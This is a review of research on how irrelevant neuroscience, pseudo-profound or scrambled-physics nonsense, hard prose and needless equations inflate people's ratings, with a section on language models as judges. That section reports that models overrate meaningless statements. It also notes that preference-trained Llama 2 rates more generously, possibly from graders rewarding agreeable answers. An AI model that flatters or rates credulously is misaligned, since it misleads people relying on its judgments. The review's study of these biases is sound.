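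The students accounted for most of this result. Among the online workers, choices did not differ significantly between pairs without neuroscience and pairs in which only the circular explanation had it. Participants also gave reasons for their choices, and in 84% of the reasons that mentioned the brain, they counted it in an explanation's favour. One person wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Others noticed that the neuroscience was irrelevant, including an online worker who complained of "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes".

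Students gave reasons that favoured the brain about twice as often as the online workers did. Weisberg and colleagues suggest this is because the students were learning about the brain at the time. They point out that the neuroscience class in 2008 was also more attracted to the irrelevant information than the novices were. If they are right, an introductory course can make the effect worse, because it teaches students that the brain matters to psychology before it teaches them to notice when a mention of the brain explains nothing.

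### Technical terms, prestige and more basic sciences

"Frontal lobe brain circuitry" is both a reference to the brain and a piece of jargon, so the effect might have come from either. The third study in the 2015 paper separated the two. Some participants read about "brain scans" and a "visual area", while others read about "fMRI scans" and the "parietal lobe". Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, estimates which parts of the brain are active by tracking changes in blood oxygen. The method section lists 170 participants, but the abstract lists 159.

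Explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.29, compared with −0.03 for the short explanations without it. The technical terms made no significant difference, so a plain reference to the brain was enough to raise the average.

This is evidence, though not very strong, against the idea that people simply reward jargon. "Parietal lobe" is mild jargon that many psychology students would know, and more demanding vocabulary might have raised or lowered the ratings. The control ratings also came from the first study, in which participants did not have to explain their ratings or pass an attention test. In the third study, Weisberg and colleagues excluded the 50 people who failed that test.

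In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) tested whether neuroscience also impresses people because it is prestigious. In four experiments with 385 students, they compared irrelevant neuroscience with irrelevant information from social science and the "hard" sciences, and asked the students how much they admired each field. They concluded that the appeal was specific to neuroscience and that its prestige did not easily account for it, and suggested that people regard the brain as the best explanation of anything mental.

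However, all of this work was about psychology, as *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* points out. Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor therefore looked at other sciences in *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* (2016). A reductive explanation refers to a more basic science, such as chemistry for a question in biology. According to Väth and colleagues, participants rated explanations in several sciences higher when they included irrelevant reductive information, so the effect is not limited to neuroscience.

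These two conclusions may be compatible. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues asked only about psychological findings, and people would expect neuroscience to be the more basic science that explains those. A general preference for reductive explanations would then look like a specific preference for neuroscience. Facts from a more prestigious science could also have failed to impress readers simply because they had so little to do with the question, a possibility that Weisberg and colleagues raise too.

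Many of the best explanations in science are reductive, so readers can reasonably treat a reference to a more fundamental science as a sign of a good explanation. Irrelevant neuroscience has the form of a reductive explanation without the content, and it misleads readers who can't see that the content is missing. Cruz and Lombrozo's later account, that jargon seems to fill gaps in an explanation, is similar but concerns the words themselves.

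Some researchers have proposed that people are intuitive dualists, who think of the mind as something more than the brain, and are therefore impressed to learn that the brain is involved in thinking at all. This idea has less support. It predicts that dualists respond most strongly to neuroscience, but experiments that measured people's beliefs about the mind have found little sign of this.

### Pictures of the brain

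The best-known version of the effect involves brain images. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) reported three experiments in which students found articles about brain research more convincing when they came with a brain image.

In the first experiment, 156 students read three invented news articles with faulty reasoning. One article argued that because watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, watching television improves mathematical ability. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar chart and one without a picture. Students agreed most strongly that the scientific reasoning made sense when the article had a brain image. The bar chart did not have this effect, although both pictures made the article seem better written.

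In the second experiment, 128 students gave slightly higher ratings to articles with a brain image than to articles with a map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. This result was weak, because McCabe and Castel's test statistic (t = 1.85) is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test.

In the third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies. Students who saw it with a brain image agreed more with the conclusion that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector, but did not think any better of the headline. The effect sizes in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40.

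McCabe and Castel argued that the pictures carried the same information and differed only in how persuasive they were, but this is doubtful for the article about television. The bar chart showed how active the temporal lobe was as a whole, while a brain image also shows which part of it was active. If two activities use the same small area, that is slightly better evidence that they have something in common, though it doesn't show that one improves the other.

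A bigger problem is that Michael and colleagues, who wanted to build on the effect, could not reproduce it. They then ran ten experiments with the BBC article and a total of 1,971 people. Combined with the original data, these gave an estimate of 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), down from the original estimate of 0.26. An effect of 0.07 points is about a tenth of a standard deviation. The interval only just reaches zero, so a tiny effect is possible, but it would hardly matter to anyone choosing an illustration.

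In *Look Again*, Hook and Farah (2013) used different articles and compared brain images with photographs and bar charts in three experiments with 988 participants. In the first, with 180 people, brain images made research seem more interesting than photographs or bar charts did, but did not significantly improve ratings of its reasoning. In the other two, with 194 and 614 people, brain images had no significant effect on any measure. In the largest experiment, agreement with the articles' conclusions averaged 3.72 out of 5 with a brain image, 3.74 with a photograph and 3.67 with a bar chart. Dualists responded to the images the same way as everyone else.

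Hook and Farah considered whether the public had become more sceptical about neuroscience. But Michael and colleagues had repeated the 2008 experiment five times to test this, and found that neuroscience in the text was still persuasive. A better explanation may be that McCabe and Castel added their pictures to articles that were already full of neuroscience. A brain image adds little once the text has mentioned the brain, and Fernandez-Duque and colleagues likewise found that images had no effect beyond that of the words. These findings don't show what effect a brain image would have beside a text that never mentions the brain.

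### Ratings from novices and experts

Julia Fischer, one of the researchers behind the 2024 replication, used the curse of knowledge for years in a lecture on good scientific practice at the University of Göttingen. Second- and third-year students of biology and biochemistry each received a slip of paper with one of the four explanations and rated it from −2 to 2. Between 2008 and 2022, leaving out two pandemic years, 887 students took part. Väth and colleagues report these averages:

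| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 | −0.55 |
| Circular | −0.04 | 0.07 | +0.11 |

The students liked the good explanation much less when it contained neuroscience, while the circular one hardly benefited. This is nearly the reverse of the original result for novices, but the neuroscience still made the students worse at telling good from bad, shrinking the gap between the two from 0.87 points to 0.21.

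One possible reason is that the added sentence presents the curse as happening "because of" brain circuitry, which competes with the real cause. Biology students, like the experts in 2008, may also have seen that the circuitry explained nothing. But this was a single item, Väth and colleagues did not test the differences statistically, and the results varied a lot from year to year. They write that a stable pattern only emerged after about 400 ratings, so the 22 students in the original study may have been too few to give a reliable result.

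Väth and colleagues then ran an online experiment with all 18 findings. They hoped for 1,000 participants and got 430, who gave 1,624 ratings. Each person was meant to see four different findings, one with each kind of explanation. On the seven-point scale, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20. As in 2015, neuroscience and quality did not interact significantly.

The effect of the neuroscience clearly depended on expertise, though. The table shows how much the neuroscience multiplied the odds of a higher rather than a lower rating, calculated from the published coefficients.

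| Expertise, as reported by the participant | People | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| General university degree | 112 | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| Doctorate in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 |

By these estimates, the irrelevant neuroscience made explanations much more appealing to people with little education, made almost no difference to people with a science degree, and made explanations less appealing to neuroscientists. The model assumes that each step up in expertise changes the effect by the same amount, so the figures for the top and bottom groups are rough.

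The effect might have been larger with the original wording. Väth and colleagues moved the neuroscience into a separate sentence so that the rest of the explanation would stay the same in both versions. This made the experiment better controlled, but the separate sentence also seemed to help readers of the 2015 materials see that the neuroscience was irrelevant.

Expertise did not help people tell good explanations from circular ones, which surprised Väth and colleagues. Some academics with years of experience gave circular explanations 2 or 3 points. In a 2019 study by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor that they cite, experts did much better, rating good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. The materials may partly explain this. Ratings in the online experiment varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations. In 2015, the good and circular explanations of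 one of the four findings differed by only a few words, and many participants could not see any difference. Someone who rates a circular explanation highly may be careless, or may think the experimenters' good explanation is not much better.

### The combined evidence

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants. They included every study they could find that compared neuroscience with other information, in text or images, whether participants rated explanations or acted as jurors in mock trials. The average effect was 0.25 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.31. With an effect of that size, a random rating of an explanation with neuroscience would exceed a random rating of one without it about 57% of the time.

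The effect varied widely between experiments, and chance would not explain about 87% of that variation. Bennett and McLaughlin also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar experiment would probably lie. It ran from −0.22 to 0.72. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one in seven would be below zero, meaning that neuroscience would make explanations seem worse. This happened when the Göttingen students judged the good explanation.

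There were also signs of publication bias, the tendency for experiments that find an effect to be published more often. The true average is therefore probably somewhat below 0.25. The same bias may have exaggerated the apparent effect of brain images, since the original result was published years before the failures to repeat it.

Some of the variation came from the type of material and the study design. Text had a larger average effect than images, as the dispute about brain pictures would suggest. Within-subjects studies found larger effects than between-subjects studies, even though seeing both versions should make it easier to notice that the neuroscience adds nothing. Perhaps people notice that one explanation has something extra and assume that more is better. Part of the difference may also come from how effect sizes were calculated, if some within-subjects studies divided by the standard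 deviation of people's changes in rating, which is usually smaller than that of the ratings themselves.

The effect was also larger when participants rated their satisfaction or how well they thought they understood than when they gave a verdict or rated how convincing something was. Bennett and McLaughlin had not planned this comparison, and the experiments also differed in other ways, so the type of question may not be the only cause of the difference. In *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, a short summary for the publisher's blog, they add that neuroscience gives people a sense of understanding without changing how much they objectively understand.

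The evidence supports a weaker version of the original claim. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to a written explanation makes it a little more satisfying to people who don't know the field, though perhaps half of the effect in the first experiment came from the extra words. The evidence that it persuades people is weaker. Readers can feel that an explanation is more complete because it mentions the frontal lobe without believing it more.

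## Meaningless statements that sound profound or scientific

The explanations in Weisberg's experiments meant something, even with irrelevant neuroscience added. Other psychologists have asked people to rate sentences that mean nothing. They call these sentences bullshit, a term they took from philosophy, where it has two definitions.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit by the speaker's attitude. Bullshitters want to impress and don't care whether what they say is true, so they can say something true by accident. Liars do care what the truth is, because they want to lead people away from it. G. A. Cohen, another philosopher, defined bullshit by the text instead. As *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit* (Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar, 2020) summarises his view, bullshit is unclear text that nobody can make clear to a reader who didn't already see a meaning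 in it.

Frankfurt's definition is hard to use in experiments because a reader can't see the speaker's attitude. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants, in which people judged whether AI text showed various kinds of disregard for truth. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Papers on experiments with meaningless sentences usually cite Frankfurt, but the sentences fit Cohen's definition better. They arguably fit Frankfurt's too, because a program that combines words at random has no concern for truth. But participants don't know that a program wrote the sentences, and can only notice that they lack meaning.

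### Sentences from a random generator

*On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) reports the first of these experiments. They used ten statements from two websites that generate them automatically. One site recombines words from the Twitter posts of Deepak Chopra, who writes about spirituality and alternative medicine, and the other uses its creator's list of profound-sounding words. Both produce grammatical sentences such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". The grammar makes these sentences more impressive than the same words in a random order, because it suggests that somebody meant something.

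Participants read that the researchers were interested in "how people experience the profound". They thought about what each statement might mean and rated it 1 ("not at all profound"), 2 ("somewhat"), 3 ("fairly"), 4 ("definitely") or 5 ("very profound").

The first study used students at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and the other three used American workers from Mechanical Turk. The second study added ten of Chopra's real posts, which the researchers chose for their vagueness. The third and fourth added motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and the third also added mundane statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". The table gives the average ratings.

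| Study | People | Generated statements | Chopra's posts | Quotations | Mundane statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 | 2.6 | | | |
| 2 | 187 | 2.46 | 2.77 | | |
| 3 | 114 | 2.72 (with the posts) | 2.72 (with the generated statements) | 3.05 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 232 | 2.29 | | 3.13 | |

On average, people found the meaningless statements somewhat profound. In the first study, 27% of the students rated them above 3 on average, and only 18% rated them below 2.

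People still preferred the real quotations. If the differences between each person's two average ratings follow a bell curve, about 85% of participants in the fourth study rated the quotations higher than the meaningless statements, compared with only about 64% in the third. But in the third study the researchers counted Chopra's posts as meaningless, and the second study had shown that people rate those posts higher than the generated statements. Some of the posts may also mean something, at least to Chopra's followers, so the fourth study is the better test.

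### Accepting everything or missing the nonsense

Pennycook and colleagues suggested two reasons why someone might rate nonsense as profound. Some people may be lenient and ready to find depth in anything. Others may discriminate poorly, failing to notice that a particular statement needs a second look.

People can be very lenient when judging statements about themselves. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave students a personality test and then a supposedly personal report on the results. Every student received the same 13 vague statements, which Forer had taken from an astrology book, and every student accepted at least eight of them.

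To separate the two explanations, Pennycook and colleagues compared the ratings with scores on a reasoning test. Each question has a tempting wrong answer, such as that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads. If good reasoners are simply harder to impress, they should also rate the quotations lower. If they are better at spotting nonsense, there should be a wider gap between their ratings of the quotations and the nonsense. The correlations with test scores were as follows.

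| Rating | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless statements | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| Quotations | −0.12 (not significant) | −0.14 |
| Quotations minus meaningless statements | 0.23 | 0.10 (not significant) |

A correlation of −0.33 means that, of two randomly chosen people, the better reasoner would give the meaningless statements the lower rating about 61% of the time.

The third study supports the idea that good reasoners discriminate better, but the fourth, with twice as many people, hardly does. In the fourth, good reasoners were slightly harder to impress in general, and reasoning correlated significantly with the gap between ratings of the quotations and the nonsense only among people who didn't know who Chopra was (0.19). Leniency certainly plays a part, since people who rated the nonsense highly also tended to rate the quotations highly, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.43. The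 22 people in the third study who rated even the mundane statements as unusually profound were also more impressed by the nonsense and did worse on the reasoning test.

The gap between the two ratings is also an imperfect measure of discrimination, because the quotations use plain words and concrete images while the generated statements use abstract buzzwords. Someone who dislikes the New Age style would rate the quotations higher without looking for meaning in either. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the measure would be better if the meaningful statements matched the meaningless ones more closely.

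### Asking how profound a statement is

The wording of the question may have encouraged high ratings. Participants read that the study was about the profound and were told to think about what each statement might mean. They then chose from five answers, four of which rated the statement as at least somewhat profound. Pennycook and colleagues point out that people may naturally assume that a statement in a psychology study was written to convey something.

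This can't be the whole explanation, because participants were willing to use the bottom of the scale, giving mundane statements a 1 about 80% of the time. But anyone can understand "Newborn babies require constant attention" and see that it isn't deep. Readers can more easily give an obscure statement the benefit of the doubt. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, whom Pennycook and colleagues quote, complains that readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp".

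Readers can also supply the missing meaning. They might take the generated statement "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" to mean that an abstract painting looks different once you know what it is about. That thought is sensible, and about as deep as the one about the wet person and the rain. Readers would be wrong to believe that the author meant this, but they rate only how profound the statement is, and that question has no right answer.

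Unlike the participants in these experiments, graders of AI answers have a question to check each answer against. If the question is how tert-butyl bromide turns into an alcohol, a grader would probably notice that random buzzwords don't answer it. So people may be better at recognising empty answers than these experiments suggest. But an AI's wrong answers are rarely empty. The technical answer in the chemistry example was wrong but made sense, so being able to spot meaningless sentences wouldn't help a grader see the error.

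The experiments also do not measure how much the impressive words add. That would require comparing each statement with a plain version that has the same meaning, and a meaningless statement has no such version. The results therefore show more about which people accept such language than about how it affects them.

### Scrambled laws of physics

In three studies with 1,948 Americans in total, Evans and colleagues made the task more like judging technical answers by replacing the buzzwords with physics terms and asking participants whether the statements were true.

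They made ten nonsense statements by replacing the central words of real physical laws with random entries from a physics glossary. One describes what happens when "the total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon is equal to its scattered matrix". Sublimation is the change from a solid straight to a gas, so it can't be magnetic, and a photon, a particle of light, can't be stiff. A separate group of 200 people confirmed that the statements sounded very scientific (4.59 out of 5) and not very profound (1.93).

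The first two studies also included ten real laws. One was a version of the second law of thermodynamics, which says that no engine can run in a cycle whose only effect is to turn heat from a source at a single temperature into work. The real and scrambled laws share a style and vocabulary, so a preference for plain language can't be mistaken for an ability to tell them apart.

Participants rated how truthful each statement was, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very"). Receptivity was a person's average rating of the nonsense. Sensitivity, which corresponds to discrimination, was their average rating of the real laws minus their average rating of the nonsense.

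The real laws averaged 3.01 and the nonsense 2.75, a small but highly statistically significant difference. Assuming a bell curve, about 67% of participants rated the real laws higher overall, compared with the 85% who preferred real quotations to pseudo-profound statements. These ratings are averages over ten statements of each kind, so a person choosing between one real law and one scrambled law would probably be right less often.

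These ratings do not show that people believed the nonsense. Both averages are near the middle of the scale, and because there was no "I don't know" option, someone with no idea would reasonably choose 3. Evans and colleagues concede that the real laws may have been too difficult for participants to judge. People also rarely see scrambled physical laws in ordinary life, where a sentence in this style usually comes from a textbook and is usually true. Given that experience, a rating of 2.75 is quite cautious.

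Accepting scientific nonsense correlated 0.60 with finding pseudo-profound statements deep, although Evans and colleagues had expected no correlation or a negative one. The same people may be impressed by both kinds of statement, or they may just give high ratings. Accepting the scientific nonsense correlated just as strongly (0.62) with accepting the real laws, which suggests considerable leniency. The second study separately measured a general habit of agreeing with questionnaire items, but this habit explained little of the leniency, since it correlated only 0.16 with accepting scientific nonsense and 0.18 with accepting the pseudo-profound kind.

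Belief in science also seems mostly to make people more lenient towards statements that sound scientific. Evans and colleagues measured this belief with statements about the value of science and its superiority to other sources of knowledge. People who believed in science more strongly gave slightly higher truth ratings to both the nonsense (a correlation of 0.12) and the real laws (0.15), and were barely better at telling them apart (0.07).

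Scientific literacy gave surprisingly little protection. In the third study, participants answered seven true-or-false questions, such as whether the centre of the Earth is very hot. Their scores did not significantly predict how true they found the nonsense. Literacy only weakened the link between the two kinds of receptivity. By the published coefficients, the link was about 0.54 for people one standard deviation above average in literacy and 0.66 for people one below.

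This is weaker evidence against the value of scientific knowledge than it looks. The third study left out the real laws, so it couldn't show whether scientifically literate people were better at telling real laws from fake ones. The test also measured general school knowledge, such as whether the centre of the Earth is hot, while judging the statements took some physics, such as knowing whether a photon can be stiff. A company that chose graders by their general education could have the same problem.

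Thinking harder may not make up for missing knowledge either. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds*, reports three studies in which people reflected on their reasons so that they could explain them to others. This made them less receptive to pseudo-profound statements but had no effect on scientific nonsense. A plausible reason is that people who can't explain "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" may blame the sentence, whereas people who can't explain magnetic sublimation can easily put it down to never having studied physics. NVIDIA's graders had to write down reasons for their choices, and this may have helped them less with technical answers than with others.

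### Who accepts such statements

By 2023 there was enough research on pseudo-profound statements for a meta-analysis. In *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*, Sepúlveda-Páez, Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues searched 451 articles and combined the suitable results in 12 analyses. According to Dolan (2025), in *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit*, these covered 46 experiments from 26 articles, with more than 13,600 participants.

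People who found the statements more profound tended to do worse on tests of cognitive reflection, which measure whether someone resists an intuitive but wrong answer. This was the strongest negative correlation, and the correlations with verbal intelligence and numerical ability were somewhat weaker. These people also had more faith in their intuition and were more likely to hold religious and paranormal beliefs and believe in conspiracy theories.

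People who were more receptive to meaningless statements also gave higher ratings to motivational quotations, which was one of the most robust links, and to mundane statements. The larger body of evidence therefore supports the conclusion of the 2015 studies that a good part of receptivity is leniency in rating. Most of the data came from the United States and Canada, and the experiments used slightly different versions of the scale.

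The correlations with ability are modest. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as less profound*, tested 672 people and found a correlation of −0.28 between IQ and profundity ratings. At that correlation, the person with the higher IQ in a randomly chosen pair would give the lower rating about 59% of the time. Hiring more intelligent graders would help a little, if people who accept empty profundity are also more likely to accept wrong answers.

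Some evidence links receptivity to meaningless statements with performance on real tasks. *Bullshit receptivity associated with poorer metacognitive accuracy and illusory feelings of success* (Hedrih, 2023) describes two studies that gave people creative problems to solve. The more receptive participants predicted their own performance less accurately and had more trouble telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones. This is closer to grading, since it involves recognising whether something works. But the problems weren't technical, and a correlation doesn't show that being impressed by empty language caused the mistakes.

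People who are bad at spotting nonsense may also not know it. Dolan's *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits* (2025) reports that the people worst at detecting pseudo-profound statements tended to overestimate their skill and to think they were better at it than others. Google's old rule about skipping tasks relied on contractors recognising their own limits. But people may find it easier to notice that they have never learned to program than that they are easily impressed.

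### Language models as judges of nonsense

AI companies increasingly use language models to judge other models' answers, but in 2023 language models rated meaningless statements as more profound than people did. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 and several smaller models on the statements from Pennycook's second study, including Chopra's posts. The models' average rating was 3.70, compared with 2.56 for people. Newly generated statements received similar ratings, so the models weren't just repeating something in their training data about the original ones.

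GPT-4 overrated the quotations and the mundane statements by about as much as the nonsense. Most of the other models overrated the nonsense more than the rest, or overrated only the nonsense, but Tk-Instruct underrated everything, including the quotations. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no difference, but showing GPT-4 a few examples brought its ratings of the nonsense down to the human level.

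People were fooled by the meaningless statements too, though less than the language models were. Herrera-Berg and colleagues count any rating below 3 as "not profound" and so conclude that only the models were fooled, but a rating of 2 on the scale meant "somewhat profound".

The version of Meta's Llama 2 trained on human preferences gave higher profundity ratings than the version without that training. Perhaps human graders had rewarded credulous or agreeable answers, and the model learned to rate generously. If so, the graders passed on a bias, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the training changes many other things about how a model answers.

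Newer models still have this problem. GMA News' *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* describes tests by Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, on OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Heilig started with a few plain sentences about a man walking down a rainy street and rewrote them with more and more far-fetched vocabulary, some of it technical. The models rated the literary quality of each version out of 10. Even with their reasoning features switched on, they gave high marks to near-total nonsense, such as a version that began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus hemorrhaged through cryptographic hash".

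Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower GPT's evaluation of that argument. This is harder to defend than a liking for surrealist prose, which is a matter of taste. The nonsense affected GPT's judgment of the argument around it, as irrelevant neuroscience affects human readers' judgments of explanations.

Models can also object to nonsense. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* describes BullshitBench, which asks models nonsensical questions and records whether they object. Until the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time. Towards the end of that year, Anthropic's Claude models began to object more than 70% of the time. Objecting to a nonsensical question is a different task from rating a statement, so a model that has learned to object may still rate meaningless statements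 too highly.

The most recent test, *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), varied the vocabulary of meaningless statements and the speaker they were attributed to. It adapted an earlier experiment in which 10,195 people in 24 countries rated the credibility of New Age statements on a seven-point scale. In the part of those data that Guan used, the statements averaged 4.34 when attributed to a scientist, above the middle of the scale, and 3.69 when attributed to a spiritual leader, below it.

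Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the same statements, both as themselves and in the role of real participants from the earlier study. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and role, the spiritual leader was rated more credible than the scientist, and in the other two the ratings were about equal. Guan then rewrote the statements in the language of physics. One included the phrase "measure the vacuum itself as an interface between entropy and symmetry". The spiritual leader's ratings fell in all twelve combinations, and the scientist was rated higher in ten.

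The models' ratings thus depended on whether the words suited the speaker, although the statements were all equally meaningless. When answering as themselves, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.3 gave the New Age statements the lowest possible rating whenever they were attributed to a scientist, and between 4 and 7 when they were attributed to a spiritual leader. The experiment used only two statements in each style, so it can't show how general this is. But a model that judges statements this way would be little help in checking an AI's technical answers, because their wording nearly always suits an expert.

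## Difficult prose and needless mathematics before academic readers

Academics read research as part of their job, so they should be harder to impress than students or online workers. But when they referee papers and choose conference talks, they sometimes judge work at the edge of their knowledge. A management professor may be an expert on surveys but have only a rough idea of queueing theory.

In *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, Armstrong (1980) drew on the Dr. Fox lecture to propose that when academics can't understand a text from a respectable source in their own field, they want to justify the time they spent on it, so they decide it must be high-level work. If so, researchers could impress their colleagues by writing less clearly.

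He first compared 10 management journals. Twenty academics judged the journals' prestige, and Armstrong took their readability from published scores on the Flesch Reading Ease test, a crude formula that counts only words and syllables:

reading ease = 207 − 1.02 × (words per sentence) − 0.85 × (syllables per 100 words).

In Armstrong's data, the less readable journals had more prestige, with a correlation of 0.67. This is weak evidence, partly because the correlation depends heavily on two journals. *Administrative Science Quarterly* had the most prestige and was the hardest to read, while *Supervisory Management* had the least and was the easiest. Without them, the correlation in his published scores is only 0.21. After correcting for the small sample, Armstrong estimated that readability explained 13% of the variation in prestige. He also acknowledged that the more prestigious journals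 may have covered more difficult subjects.

### Rewritten conclusions

Armstrong therefore ran an experiment that kept the subject the same. He took the conclusions of four published papers, one of them his own, and made them easier to read by cutting unnecessary words, replacing difficult ones and splitting long sentences. He also made harder versions of two of the conclusions by doing the reverse.

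In 1979, thirty-two management academics at three American universities read one version of each passage and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7. Most had refereed for journals. The table gives the average ratings. The numbers in brackets are scores on the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs.

| Subject of the paper | Easy version | Original | Difficult version |
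|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and retail growth | 3.2 (9.8) | 3.9 (16.0) | 3.6 (21.6) |
| Paying people to answer postal surveys | 3.7 (8.3) | 4.3 (15.4) | 4.1 (21.3) |
| Marketing professional services | 3.5 (7.6) | 3.6 (14.0) | |
| When to give up waiting in a queue | 2.9 (10.2) | 4.6 (16.7) | |

The academics rated the research lower when they read the simplified versions, and the difference was statistically significant. But the versions rewritten to be harder also scored slightly below the originals.

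More than half of the total gap between the easy versions and the originals came from the paper on queues. It was probably the most mathematical of the four, so many of the academics may have had trouble judging its content and relied more on its style. This explanation is only a guess, because it rests on one passage with about 16 readers for each version.

The easy versions were also far easier to read than any of the journals, and a conclusion that a 14-year-old could read may not have looked like academic work. Armstrong did the rewriting himself and judged that the content had stayed the same, but some of the adverbs and adjectives he cut may have been qualifications that a careful reader would notice were gone.

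A larger experiment had the opposite result. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) took 30 papers by economics doctoral students in New Zealand and had professional editors make them easier to read. Thirty economists each judged five original papers and five edited ones, without seeing both versions of any paper. They rated the edited papers 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale, or about 0.2 standard deviations, and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. Half of the economists spent no more than about four and a half minutes per paper, so first impressions could easily have influenced their judgments.

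To explain why their results differ from Armstrong's, Feld and colleagues point to his small sample, his lack of training as an editor, and the spread of the plain language movement since 1979. The original texts probably matter too. Armstrong simplified prose that journals had already accepted, while Feld's editors worked on students' drafts, most of them by people whose first language wasn't English. The editors also rearranged introductions so that readers could find the main message, which helps a paper more than shorter words do. And the economists mostly judged papers in their own branch of economics, where they had less need of cues.

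### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and came to suspect that his new colleagues were too impressed by mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he tested this on 200 American Mechanical Turk users who reported having a postgraduate degree (88% a master's, the rest a doctorate).

Participants in Eriksson's experiment read the abstracts of two real papers, one about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. They rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", including an equation that Eriksson had adapted from a paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols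 could stand for.

The table shows how much higher people rated the abstract with the equation than the one without. The last column is calculated from the averages and standard deviations, assuming a bell curve.

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the equation | Share preferring the abstract with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | 47% |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | 57% |
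| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 62% |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 72% |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 59% |

The equation's advantage was significant overall and in the last two fields, and it differed significantly between fields. Too few people had medical degrees to draw conclusions about them. Experience of reading research did not reduce the advantage. It was at least as large for the most experienced readers, with over 100 reports behind them, as for the next group down, with 10 to 100.

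People trained in mathematics or science did not rate the abstract higher for including the equation, much as the neuroscientists in 2008 did not rate explanations higher for including irrelevant brain circuitry. But they hardly rated the abstract lower either, although it ended in nonsense. They may have skipped the equation or assumed that the full paper would explain it. Eriksson also notes that they could have differed from the other participants in something besides mathematical training.

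The experiment had no control sentence, such as an equally irrelevant remark in plain words, so the effect of the mathematics can't be separated from the effect of a longer abstract. Length alone accounted for about half of the early neuroscience effect. Readers may also have concluded that the researchers had built a model as well as collecting data, since the added sentence referred to one. That conclusion would have been wrong, but it would have been a fair reason to think more of the work.

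### Needlessly long words

Many students act as if Armstrong's hypothesis were true. Of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested whether this works and concluded that it backfires.

His five experiments used Stanford undergraduates as readers. In the first, he took six applications to study English literature and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Readers decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. In the other four, they rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7.

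| Text | Readers | What made it harder to read | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 71 | Longest synonyms | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Descartes, named as the author | 39, with the next row | A more complex translation | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Descartes, with no author named | | A more complex translation | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Sociology dissertation abstract | 85 | Its original long words | 4.80 | 4.26 |
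| Application | 51 | An awkward font | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| Application | 27 | A printer low on toner | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The sociology abstract is the most useful of these tests because the other two results have alternative explanations. The thesaurus may have ruined the applications, and one translator of Descartes may have been better than the other. For the sociology test, Oppenheimer chose the abstract with the largest share of long words from a set of 25 abstracts and used a thesaurus to replace those words with shorter ones. Students judged the simplified version's author to be more intelligent, by about 0.44 standard deviations.

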